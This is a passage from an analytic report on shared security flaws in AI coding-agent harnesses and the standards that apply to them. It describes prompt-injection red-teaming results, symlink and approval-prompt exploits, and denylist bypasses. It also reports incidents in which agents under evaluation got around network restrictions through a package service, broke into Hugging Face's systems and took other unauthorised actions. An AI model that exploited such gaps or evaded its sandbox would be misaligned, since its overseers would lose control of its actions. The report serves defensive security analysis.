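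If a shared design assumption causes a flaw, the flaw should appear in harnesses that share no code, and it should persist after a change of model, even to a better one. Harnesses whose designers didn't make the assumption should mostly avoid the flaw. The claim would be weaker if the flaws were just the bugs that any young software has, or if researchers who also counted the harnesses where they didn't find a flaw showed that most flaws affect only one vendor.

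### Programs that fail together

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program, running all the versions at once and taking a majority vote. The method works as well as its theory predicts only if the versions fail independently, meaning that one version's failure doesn't make another's more likely.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and each version ran one million tests. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 tests, and eight failed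 together in two of those. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, only about 127 tests would have had multiple failures.

Some of the common faults came from false beliefs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They didn't think the specification was to blame. Testing may also have caught individual slips but missed the common misconceptions. The same could easily happen with harnesses, since a vendor's tests mostly cover the dangers its designers thought of.

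The same mistake didn't always have the same effect. The mistake about straight lines made one version fail 231 times and another only 37, because the rest of each program was different. Adversa AI also had to adapt its symlink attack for Cursor, but needing a different exploit is only weak evidence against a shared assumption.

The experiment used one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines. Supporters of the voting method attacked it, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about the work. Butler and Finelli's NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, also found the independence assumption problematic.

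### What would six failures out of six mean?

To illustrate how much a common cause matters, suppose each of six harnesses has a 30% chance of containing a certain flaw. If the chances are independent, the probability that all six have it is 0.3⁶, or about 0.0007.

Suppose a common cause is present 20% of the time and makes all six harnesses fail. Each harness still fails 30% of the time overall if it fails 12.5% of the time when the cause is absent, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. If those other failures are independent, all six harnesses fail together with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125⁶, or about 0.20. A joint failure is therefore more than 270 times as likely as it would be if all failures were independent.

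Six failures out of six are therefore good evidence that the failures are connected, but they don't show what connects them. The common cause could be a false belief, a library or a weakness in the model. There may also be no single cause. Suppose a quarter of flaw types are hard to avoid, so that each vendor has a 90% chance of getting each one wrong, and the chance for the rest is 10%. Each harness still has a 30% chance of failing overall, and all six fail together about 13% of the time, even though the vendors made their mistakes independently.

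Searching for many types of flaw weakens the inference further. If six independent harnesses each have a 30% chance of having any given flaw, researchers who test for 1,000 types have about a 52% chance of finding at least one that affects all six. Testing many products weakens it too. Among 40 such harnesses, 12 would have a given flaw on average, so readers can't judge the significance of a report that names six affected products unless it also gives the number tested.

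### How much is selective reporting?

Researchers have good reason to look for flaws that affect many vendors, because a flaw in six products gets more attention than a flaw in one. Several of the companies that published these findings also sell security products. Even the survey of 40 harnesses by Zhu and colleagues drew 12 of its 75 initial records from security disclosures and CVEs, which gave products with known flaws an extra chance of being included.

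But selection can't explain the whole pattern. Marzouk found weaknesses in every AI editor he tested, so the failure rate in his sample is known. The hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 named Claude Code, Codex and Cursor as targets beforehand, and contestants broke all three. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reports that several entries against Claude Code and Codex used vulnerabilities that the vendors already knew about. Different people were evidently finding the same flaws, which makes it less likely that the pattern reflects one researcher's habits.

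Selective reporting has probably made the flaws look more universal than they are, since tests that also count failed attacks find them less widespread. In the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, attacks on path restriction nearly always worked on four harnesses and never worked on the other two. A failure in four out of six harnesses still needs explaining.

### How much is shared code?

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) is the classic warning about shared code. Microsoft Windows then made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States. Worms such as Slammer spread quickly because the next computer they reached was very likely to run the same software. Geer and colleagues called this cascade failure and noted that spare computers don't help if they all have the same vulnerability. They recommended diversity, as with farmers who grow more than one crop.

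A trade association that had long campaigned against Microsoft's dominance published the report, and the argument was controversial. Geer (2003) exchanged views with Dave Aucsmith in *Monopoly Considered Harmful* after heated discussion of whether monocultures existed and what they implied.

Coding harnesses are less uniform than Windows computers were, but they aren't all independent. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), a study of how harnesses change, notes that Qwen Code began as a copy of Gemini CLI, though its developers later replaced the part that handles permissions. The two may therefore not be separate evidence in a count of affected vendors. Many sandboxes also rely on the same container software, and Rashidi cites a 2024 flaw in one such component, runc, that let a program escape to the host machine.

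But shared code doesn't explain the path results. Qwen Code and Gemini CLI did about equally badly, but so did Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, which both came out before Gemini CLI. Shared code also can't explain why a symlink could mislead editors and terminal agents from so many companies.

If the products share a design assumption rather than code, the danger is smaller than in a true monoculture, because an attacker usually has to rework the exploit for each product. But using two vendors' agents as insurance also protects a company less than it seems to, because both may be built on the same mistaken assumption.

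### How much is a weakness in the models?

The harness flaws may recur simply because all the vendors build on language models, and all language models can mistake data for instructions.

The best evidence that the models share a weakness comes from a public red-teaming competition, in which people are permitted to attack systems to find their faults. Gray Swan ran it with the UK AI Security Institute, several AI companies and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. The attacks were indirect injections, and in most scenarios they had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final message.

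Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate across the coding scenarios was 2.5%. The attackers could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers rarely have that much information, so they would probably do worse on a single attempt. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes an earlier contest that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on agents using 22 models, so the problem isn't limited to one event.

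The researchers then tried 2,679 successful attacks on the other models. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others, while attacks that had succeeded against the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues think this suggests something common in how models learn to follow instructions. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says only that such attacks "potentially" exploit a shared weakness. That caution seems right, since one participant wrote all 63 attacks in that family and contestants could reuse a successful idea on other models.

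The shared weakness explains why hostile text keeps getting through, but not what the harness allows afterwards. Zhu and colleagues ran the same model in all six harnesses, so the model alone can't explain the sharp differences in their path results. Some flaws, such as Plugin4Shell, can be exploited without deceiving the model.

In most of the other cases, the attack needed both a model that followed the stranger's text and a harness that let the resulting action through. Fixing either would have stopped it, so the model's weakness and the harness's assumption both caused the failure. Vendors have more control over the harness's assumption. Dziemian and colleagues also conclude that better training won't be enough and that agents need limits built into the surrounding system.

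Gray Swan has kept repeating the competition and, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), has also set up a three-week bug bounty for prompt injection against production harnesses. If Gray Swan publishes which attacks work on more than one harness, the results could help show how much the model and the harness each contribute to the failures.

### Are these just ordinary bugs?

Misleading file links, dangerous command options and badly quoted web addresses all caused security problems long before AI agents. Coding harnesses are new and change quickly, so perhaps their developers are just repeating mistakes that other developers made early on.

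Some evidence supports this. At Pwn2Own, a single failure to sanitize input was enough to compromise Codex, and the standard catalogue already had an entry for that type of weakness. Rashidi also cites a study of 1,899 open-source MCP servers, in which traditional vulnerabilities were slightly more common (7.2% of servers) than tool poisoning (5.5%), a newer flaw in which a tool's description contains hostile instructions.

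*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and other organisations, makes a related argument. It examines eleven real attacks on agents and assigns each to one or more security principles that engineers have known for decades:

| Principle | What it requires | Attacks that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Secrets don't reach places that shouldn't have them | 11 |
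| Least privilege | Each part has only the permissions its task needs | 6 |
| Complete mediation | Every request gets a check | 3 |
| Tamper resistance | An attacker can't alter the part that enforces the rules | 2 |
| Human weak link | The design allows for people's mistakes | 2 |

Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, could edit its own settings, so hostile text could get it to approve new commands for itself, which broke tamper resistance. Claude Code ran a network diagnostic command without asking because Anthropic had treated it as harmless, but its address lookup could leak a secret. In the later Hugging Face leak, an approved route again reached further than Anthropic had assumed.

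The count has three weaknesses. For an attack on Cursor, the paper's table marks two broken principles, but its text lists four. A principle that all eleven attacks broke can't be used to tell one cause from another. Ten of the eleven attacks come from one blog, Embrace The Red, which the paper also lists as an affiliation, so they are a poor sample for judging how common each failure is.

Knowing which principle was broken doesn't explain why capable engineers at several companies let it happen. According to the paper, the old principles are hard to apply to agents. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. An agent is given its task in a sentence, and the task may change as it works, so nobody can write a complete list beforehand. This explanation is close to Knight and Leveson's suggestion that people make mistakes where the problem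 is hardest, and it doesn't require the vendors to share a false belief.

*The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite* (2026) compared three open-source harnesses chosen for their very different design philosophies and found that defects recurred at the same four architectural seams. This also suggests that the job harnesses do may be part of the cause. But three harnesses are a small sample, and the paper calls its classification illustrative.

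The systems paper also discusses an incident that involved no injection. OpenAI was running agents in internal evaluations with some of the model's safeguards off. It had blocked direct connections, but a shared service for downloading software packages could still make outside requests on the agents' behalf. The agents used this service to get around their network restrictions, then broke into Hugging Face's systems. Because the setting was unusual, the incident is weak evidence of how often commercial harnesses fail, but it shows that the assumption behind a barrier can be wrong even without an outside attacker.

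### What the designers believed

Evidence of a shared belief should include more than the failures it is supposed to explain, and some vendors have said what they believed. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic rejected symlink reports, saying that the user had approved the action. The developers of the GitHub assistant that IBM tested likewise counted a maintainer's tag as approval. Each vendor treated approval as covering consequences that the person giving it had no practical way to see.

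A company may say this afterwards to avoid paying a bounty or issuing a CVE. But the products are consistent with the stated belief, since their prompts showed a file name or a command and not the effect. It is also hard to call something an ordinary mistake when the vendor has seen the report and defends the behavior as intended.

Developers' use of command denylists suggests another widespread belief, that a command's text reveals what it will do. A tool called ShellSieve tested 1,709 denylists from public repositories, and Rashidi reports that between 69.0% and 98.6% of them were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. Anthropic's 23 checks on git commands failed for much the same reason. Developers copy settings from one another, so the mistakes in these lists aren't independent, but copying is also one way a false belief spreads.

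Rashidi's review of 39 papers identifies a broader pattern, in which a system checks authorisation once and then trusts it indefinitely. The pattern appears in permissions, file checks, tool registrations and plugins, and closely resembles Meged's trust handoff. Rashidi presents it as an interpretation rather than a measured result. It helps readers notice similarities, but it is so broad that it could group together flaws with different causes.

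### Which explanation fits which flaw?

No single explanation covers all the cases, and several flaws have more than one cause. For each case, the table lists the explanation that best fits the current evidence.

| Flaw | Best explanation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts that hide the real file or effect | Shared assumption, combined with an old type of bug | Separate products had it, and several vendors defended it |
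| Folder trust that extends to later changes | Shared assumption, but not a universal one | Claude Code and Gemini CLI run new hooks under the old approval; Codex asks again |
| Trust handoffs in CI workflows | Probably a shared assumption | Anthropic's published report and OpenAI's shared folder fit well; the git flaw is closer to an ordinary bug |
| Editor features that an agent can trigger (IDEsaster) | Shared assumption and shared code | Many of the editors derive from VS Code, but others with their own code failed too |
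| Unchecked plugin versions (Plugin4Shell) | Ordinary omission, exposed by git's conventions | Four vendors left out the same simple comparison |
| OpenCode's login pages | Shared code | The fault was in a borrowed library |
| Built-in browsers | Mostly separate mistakes | Five products failed in several different ways |
| Agents that follow hostile text | Weakness in the models | Successful attacks often transfer between models |

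The evidence for a shared assumption is strongest in approval and folder trust, where there are similar failures and statements from the vendors. It is weaker for the CI workflows that prompted Meged's remark, because nobody has published how many comparable workflows lack the flaw.

There is also no single assumption that all the vendors hold. Codex, for instance, did well on hooks and path attacks but not on plugins or in OpenAI's own CI job. Vendors seem to hold overlapping sets of assumptions, and a company that has recognized one as wrong may still rely on another.

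A better test would choose the types of flaw in advance, try each on every major harness and publish the attempts that failed as well as those that succeeded. It could also measure what changes when a vendor alters a design. If Codex resisted the path attacks because its sandbox also confines the programs an agent starts, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot and Qwen Code should resist them too once they run under equivalent limits.

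## What do existing standards and guidance ask of a harness?

In December 2026, vendors that wanted to check their harnesses for mistaken assumptions had plenty of published advice but few requirements to check against. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose security guidance companies in many countries follow, was still working on its controls for agents. Industry groups had published recommendations. The European Union had a binding law on software security, but lawmakers wrote it for digital products in general.

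A US executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence", and NIST has renamed some of its projects to match. The "SI agents" in its recent documents are the same kind of system as the "AI agents" in its earlier ones.

### What NIST has planned and what it has finished

NIST began with a request for information on agent security, which its Center for AI Standards and Innovation issued in January 2026. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices*, the center asked about threats, good practice, ways to assess an agent's security, and whether operators can monitor or constrain the environment an agent runs in. The last question concerns the harness most directly. *NIST Requesting Industry Input on Security Risks, Safeguards for Agentic AI* (Collins, 2026) reports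 that the request also covered vulnerabilities that agents share with older software. Replies were due by 9 March.

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February, before that deadline. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three lines of work: helping industry develop standards, supporting open-source protocols, and researching agent security and identity. *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the planned guidelines as voluntary and leaves the standards to industry. NIST also plans security evaluations that would let consumers compare products. These could eventually supply the independent comparison that Anthropic said in April the field lacked, if NIST tests whole harnesses as well as models.

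NIST's control overlays would come closest to a list of requirements. Its Special Publication (SP) 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must apply and many companies adopt by choice. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, its writers can select controls, modify them, add guidance and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open.

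NIST has proposed five control overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. ObjectSecurity, a security vendor, says the single-agent overlay will cover coding assistants. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on 20 October 2026, still lists both agent overlays as proposals. The one outline available for comment, from January, concerns predictive AI, such as systems that score credit applications.

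An agent overlay could be useful because the catalogue already has controls that bear on several of the harness flaws, but they are general, and each assessor has to work out what they mean for an agent. SI-7, for example, covers software integrity. An overlay could state that, for a harness, this includes comparing every installed plugin with its pinned version, a check that four vendors left out in Plugin4Shell. SC-39 covers keeping running processes separate. Applying it to Gemini CLI might have led somebody to ask whether the child process could inspect its parent.

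NIST also publishes procedures for assessing the controls in the catalogue, which a conformance test for agents could build on. The controls apply to the organisation that runs a system, not directly to the company that sold it. They would affect a harness vendor mainly if customers refused to buy a product that made them fail an assessment.

### Who is the agent acting for?

A coding harness on a developer's machine usually runs under the developer's account, so a log may not show whether the person or the agent took an action. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence addressed this problem in a draft concept paper in February 2026. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the draft's premise is that organisations should give agents their own identities instead of running them as anonymous automation under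 shared credentials. NIST also asks in the draft whether an agent's identity should last or belong to one task, and how an organisation should issue and revoke the agent's credentials.

NIST's proposed project covers agents that use tools to take actions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards* reports that the project excludes systems consisting only of a language model. NIST hopes to reuse existing standards such as OAuth, which lets a person grant a program limited access to an account without sharing the password.

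The paper drew more than 600 responses, and on 27 October NIST published ten design tenets based partly on them. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the tenets. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. People should become involved as the stakes rise. A record that the agent can't alter should show what it did.

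The principle most relevant to harness flaws is that an agent's permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try. Cursor broke this rule by letting its agent choose the sandbox's working folder, and Amp broke it by letting its agent edit its own settings. In both cases, the agent could change part of the security policy that was supposed to restrict it.

NIST also wants the tenets to prevent "confused deputy" attacks, in which someone tricks a program into using its authority on their behalf. In the attack on Google's adk-python, for example, one agent prompted another with more privileges. The remedy combines several tenets, including least privilege and access decisions made by fixed rules instead of a model.

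These tenets would not have corrected the approval prompts in GhostApproval, because asking a person to approve a risky edit helps only if the person sees the real file. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully satisfy every tenet. It plans demonstrations and a detailed practice guide, so for now a vendor can use the tenets as design advice but can't claim to have passed them.

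On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a related draft taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems and mitigations for them (SP 2400-102). It is open for comment until 18 December. Its index lets readers refer to individual types of attack, so several vendors' advisories could cite the same entry. That would link flaws that now have only separate CVE identifiers, but the taxonomy wouldn't require any vendor to fix them.

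### The October incident practices

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published on 16 October 2026, is the most concrete US document that is already final. It sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, handling, recovering from and reporting incidents. NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA wrote it after a series of escapes by agents under test. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 disclosures by four AI companies between July and October of unauthorised agent actions, about half of which reached an outside party.

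The main audience is organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies say some practices may also apply to organisations that deploy agents. They don't address harness makers as a group, but their definition of an agent includes the harness, the "scaffolding software" that gives a model its tools.

Several of the controls would fit an ordinary coding harness. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend least privilege, single-use machines, and network access only to listed destinations through a monitored gateway. They also advise operators to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes. OpenAI assumed the opposite in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. The recommended gateway would have helped there only if it had also limited what the package service could fetch.

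National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that, under the later practices, operators should monitor the model, harness, host machine and network separately, and keep agents away from the monitors and logs. Before restarting after an incident, operators should rebuild the harness code and tool settings from verified copies and check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. A replay is the closest thing in the document to a conformance test, because it is repeatable and has a clear result. But each organisation would run its own, so the results wouldn't be comparable across vendors.

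The agencies also call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Commercial harnesses face a similar choice, since a second model now often reviews the agent's actions. If that model is unreachable, the harness can stop, ask the user, or continue without a review. Continuing is convenient, but it gives an attacker a reason to disable the reviewer.

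The definition of an "SI control incident" excludes most of the attacks that researchers have demonstrated on harnesses. It covers significant *uninstructed* actions, and the agencies count actions caused by prompt injection as instructed. For example, when an issue filed by a stranger led an agent to leak a token, the leak would count as an instructed action.

In TechRadar, the Mitiga executive calls this a blind spot. He also objects that the list of layers to monitor omits the accounts and access tokens an agent uses in other companies' systems. His company sells security services, but he is right about the tokens, because the receiving system's log is evidence that the agent didn't write. Excluding prompt injection affects counting and reporting more than prevention. A network allowlist blocks the same connection whether the agent or an attacker was behind it, but an organisation that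 records only control incidents would miss the harness failures that attackers cause.

Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the practices to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, although they are not legal guidance. If courts or insurers use them that way, the practices could influence vendors without becoming law.

NIST is preparing further guidance. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice of 2 November, announced a report on a workshop with more than 400 participants and listed an update of SP 800-61, NIST's general incident guidance, as future work. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the update may have one part on security attacks and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The same guidance would then cover both attacks on agents and agents' own failures.

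### The Frontier Model Forum, layer by layer

The Frontier Model Forum's brief of 3 June 2026 covers ordinary use of agents, including prompt injection, which the October definition leaves out. The Forum divides an agent into the model, the system controls around it, the harness and the tools. Because it treats sandboxes and network limits as system controls, its advice under "harness" covers only part of what a harness does in the wider sense.

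The brief describes training that makes security a priority and teaches the model whose instructions take precedence. The Forum doesn't think detection is reliable enough to depend on alone. It recommends fixed limits outside the model's reasoning, where hostile text can't override them, and suggests adding classifiers that estimate whether something is an attack.

The fixed limits include sandboxing, file boundaries and rules about outgoing network traffic. Some products also let a user grant one-time access to sensitive information, or run an agent "logged out", without the user's credentials. A more ambitious design, CaMeL, converts the user's request into a program in a restricted language. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces rules about its use.

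CaMeL's tracking addresses the assumption behind trust handoffs that data is safe for any later use once it has passed one check. In OpenAI's CI job, a record of where the instruction file came from would have served as a warning in the second run, but only if the record still existed after the first run ended. A design that tracks data within a single run could still lose that record when data passes through a shared folder.

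The Forum recommends monitoring, verifying and logging actions as they pass through the harness. It warns that hostile text can enter an agent's memory and influence the agent long after the original source is gone. Some developers mark outside text to show the model that it came from elsewhere, or use a second system to check the agent's reasoning for signs of injection.

Another harness control stops agents from automatically opening web addresses that aren't already publicly indexed. Attackers often put stolen data in the address itself, and an address made that way won't be in any index. The control guards against the assumption that fetching a page is harmless, but it might not have stopped the leak through Hugging Face's download counters, because the attacker's public files could have been indexed.

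For tools, the brief describes directories of vetted products and suggests testing anything else in a sandbox before giving it real data. Plugin4Shell shows that vetting protects a user only if the harness installs the vetted version, and the brief doesn't mention checking for this.

The Forum also discusses a rule that no agent may have the whole "lethal trifecta" at once, which would have had a large effect on the CI workflows. Google's issue-sorting job had all three parts, and removing any one of them, such as outside communication, would have made its secrets much harder to steal. The Forum presents the rule as an option for riskier uses and notes that it makes agents less useful.

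The Forum recommends human confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions, but warns that this may give only an illusion of oversight if people click through the prompts. It doesn't say what a prompt has to show, so a vendor could follow the advice and still display a link's name instead of the file it points to.

The brief also lists no duties for "tooling and harness providers", although it explains who they are and gives model developers and deployers specific jobs, such as defending against injection and limiting access. The gap may not matter to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all members of the Forum, because they are both model developers and harness providers. Smaller companies that build a harness around someone else's model could use the guidance most, but they get less of it.

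### Guidance for organisations that use agents

Other advice is for customers, who can't rewrite the harness but can choose how to run it. On 30 April 2026, intelligence and cybersecurity agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published "Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services". Edwards (2026) reports in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* that the guidance concerns critical infrastructure and defence. The guidance groups the risks under privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability, and recommends introducing agents gradually, with strong monitoring and human oversight.

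Gradual deployment would limit the damage from a mistaken assumption that nobody has found yet. For example, a team could let an agent sort internal bug reports before letting it read reports from strangers. But customers can't easily see that a product's allowlist has no effect, as happened with Gemini CLI, so their caution can't replace a check by the vendor.

The Coalition for Secure AI is an industry project whose founding members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its *AI Incident Response* (2026) distinguishes AI providers' responsibilities from their customers' and aligns its advice with NIST's SP 800-61. That division matters after an attack on a harness, because the vendor can fix the software but the customer has to replace the exposed credentials. The framework deals more with responding to failures than with designing harnesses to avoid them. The Coalition also published a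 paper on the future of agent security in March. The Frontier Model Forum cites that paper, along with a list of common agent risks from the security organisation OWASP, among efforts towards shared practice.

### What MCP requires of a harness

Unlike this guidance, the MCP specification sets requirements that software has to meet to implement the protocol correctly. It distinguishes what an implementation "must" do from what it "should" do, and most of its protections for users fall under the weaker "should".

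In the version dated 25 November 2025, a person "should" always be able to refuse a tool call, and the harness should show the user a tool's inputs before sending them to a server. A stricter rule covers the descriptions that servers attach to their tools, such as a label stating that a tool only reads data. The harness must treat these descriptions as untrusted unless the server is trusted.

The rule on labels contradicts the assumption, which caused trouble elsewhere, that an action called read-only can do no harm. But the rule covers only tools that arrive through MCP, so it would not have covered Claude Code's own list of read-only commands, which could reach files outside the workspace. Even an accurate label from a trusted server doesn't show where the data goes after the agent reads it.

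Showing the inputs is weak protection when they don't reveal what an action will do. In SymJack, the user could read the entire command but had no way to tell that it would overwrite the agent's configuration. A harness that applied MCP's advice to its own shell tool would have shown the same prompt. To fix this, the specification would have to call for showing an action's effect as well as its text.

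MCP's security guidance also covers servers that run on the user's machine. A harness that offers one-click setup must display the complete command and get explicit approval before running it. That would guard against a repository or web page that tries to start a program unnoticed, but only if the harness asks the user and waits for an answer. The specification states that the protocol can't enforce its consent principles. The Frontier Model Forum also cites NSA guidance on the protocol from May 2026.

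### European standards and law

ETSI, a European standards organisation, published a security baseline for AI systems as a technical specification in April 2025. It announced the European Standard based on that specification, EN 304 223, in January 2026. The standard's 13 principles cover an AI system from design to retirement. Following the standard is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it.

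One provision requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and to assess the risks of those permissions. If applied seriously, this provision would have called into question the broad access that Google's and Anthropic's CI agents had. Under the standard, developers should also make it easy for people to assess the outputs they are responsible for. An assessor could cite that against a misleading approval prompt, but the wording covers AI outputs in general, and a vendor could reasonably dispute whether it applies to a file name in a dialog box.

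The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding. It doesn't mention agent harnesses, but it covers "products with digital elements" supplied commercially in the EU, including downloaded software, so it probably applies to most commercial coding harnesses that run on a user's computer. Under the text adopted in 2024, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, with an early warning within 24 hours. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027.

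Those later duties include secure default settings and a limited attack surface. Many of the protections that Zhu and colleagues surveyed are off by default. From December 2027, a manufacturer would need to justify such defaults in a risk assessment.

The Act also requires manufacturers to publish information about vulnerabilities once a fix is available, so that users can identify affected versions. Anomaly quietly fixed OpenCode, and Anthropic quietly fixed Plugin4Shell. If the Act covers their products, similar undisclosed fixes after December 2027 could breach it.

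The Act requires manufacturers to assess risks from reasonably foreseeable use as well as intended use. This makes it harder for a vendor to argue that a flaw outside its threat model isn't a vulnerability and needs no notice. Opening a stranger's repository in a coding agent is surely foreseeable. Regulators haven't yet had to decide whether the user's click on a trust prompt changes the vendor's obligations.

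Under the Act, manufacturers assess the compliance of most products themselves. Its requirements are general and don't include resolving a symbolic link before displaying it. A company that shares the industry's mistaken assumption could therefore honestly assess its own harness as compliant.

### A specification for checking actions as they happen

Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM), which Herman Errico published in February 2026, is much closer to the way a harness works. An AARM system intercepts each action before it runs, compares it with a policy and with what the user set out to do, and decides whether to allow it. It keeps a record of earlier events in the session and produces a log that reveals tampering. The specification sets minimum requirements for products that claim to conform.

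The record of earlier events would address the assumption that individually safe actions are also safe in sequence. In the Hugging Face leak, it would have given the system grounds to block requests even to an approved site. The comparison with the user's purpose is less reliable because software has to infer that purpose from a sentence or two.

How well such a system handles links depends on where the developer puts the check. AARM allows several places, including a gateway between the agent and its tools and a monitor in the operating system's kernel. The gateway might receive only the harmless name in the agent's request, while the kernel monitor can detect which file the program opens. Two conforming products could therefore give different protection against the same symlink attack, unless the conformance test included such an attack.

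The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Issuer and document | Scope | Binding or voluntary | Conformance test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST: AI Agent Standards Initiative | Agent standards, protocols and research | Voluntary | Security evaluations planned | Under way since February 2026 |
| NIST: agent control overlays | Organisations that run agents | Voluntary guidelines based on controls that federal agencies must apply | Procedures for the underlying controls, none specific to agents | Proposed |
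| NIST's identity project, as Biometric Update describes it | Agents' identities and permissions | Voluntary | None | Draft concept paper and ten tenets published; practice guide planned |
| NIST: SP 2400-102 | Terms for attacks and mitigations | Voluntary | None | Draft, open for comment until 18 December |
| NIST, NSA and CISA: incident practices | Training and evaluation of capable agents | Voluntary | None in common; operators replay their own incidents | Version 1.0, October 2026 |
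| Five countries' agencies: agent adoption guidance | Critical infrastructure and defence | Voluntary | None | Published April 2026 |
| Frontier Model Forum: security brief | Models, systems, harnesses and tools | Voluntary | None | Published June 2026 |
| Coalition for Secure AI: incident framework | AI providers and their customers | Voluntary | None | Published March 2026 |
| MCP project: specification | Software that implements MCP | Voluntary to adopt, with some mandatory rules for those who do | None for user consent in the specification | Published in dated versions |
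| ETSI: EN 304 223 | AI models and systems | Voluntary | None in the standard itself | Published; announced January 2026 |
| European Union: Cyber Resilience Act | Commercial digital products | Binding | Conformity assessment, usually by the manufacturer | Reporting duties since September 2026; most others from December 2027 |
| Errico: AARM | Checks on agents' actions as they run | Voluntary | Sets minimum conformance requirements | Published February 2026 |

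## How do vendors learn from each other's failures today?

Vendors have no agreed list of requirements for harnesses, so they learn which assumptions are dangerous mainly from reported flaws. These reports usually go privately to one company. What its competitors learn depends on what that company or the researcher later publishes.

### From a private report to a public record

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher privately tells the vendor about a flaw, allows time for a fix, then publishes the details. *CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps coordinate disclosures, describes the roles. A finder discovers the flaw, a reporter tells the vendor, and deployers run the software that needs the fix. Sometimes a coordinator helps them work together.

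When a researcher reports a flaw, the vendor first decides whether the report is valid and how urgent it is. If it accepts the report, it normally writes a patch, publishes an advisory listing the affected versions and obtains a CVE. The researcher then publishes a write-up. Competitors can learn from each of these. A patch shows what changed, at least if the code is public, and a CVE record puts the flaw in public databases. But the write-up is often the only document that explains the mistaken assumption behind the flaw, and a competitor needs that explanation to find the same mistake in its own product.

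The process often stops before the vendor discloses the flaw. If a vendor decides that a report falls outside its threat model, as Anthropic did with GhostApproval, there may be no advisory or CVE, and competitors will hear about the flaw only if the researcher publishes. A vendor can also fix a flaw without announcing it, as Anomaly did with OpenCode.

Vendors have a commercial reason to say little about their security failures. A company that explains its mistake gets the bad publicity, while much of the benefit goes to competitors, who can check their own products for the same flaw. Even if every vendor fixes its own flaws promptly, vendors will probably publish less about them than the industry needs.

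CISA wrote *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* with the NSA and agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and the UK to help companies set up a process for handling vulnerability reports. According to CPO Magazine, the advice covers assigning CVEs and using government teams or other intermediaries.

### When several vendors have the same flaw

A flaw that affects several vendors is harder to disclose, because somebody has to decide which companies to tell and when to publish. In the GhostApproval and Plugin4Shell cases, the researchers made those decisions themselves and published both times while some products still had no fix.

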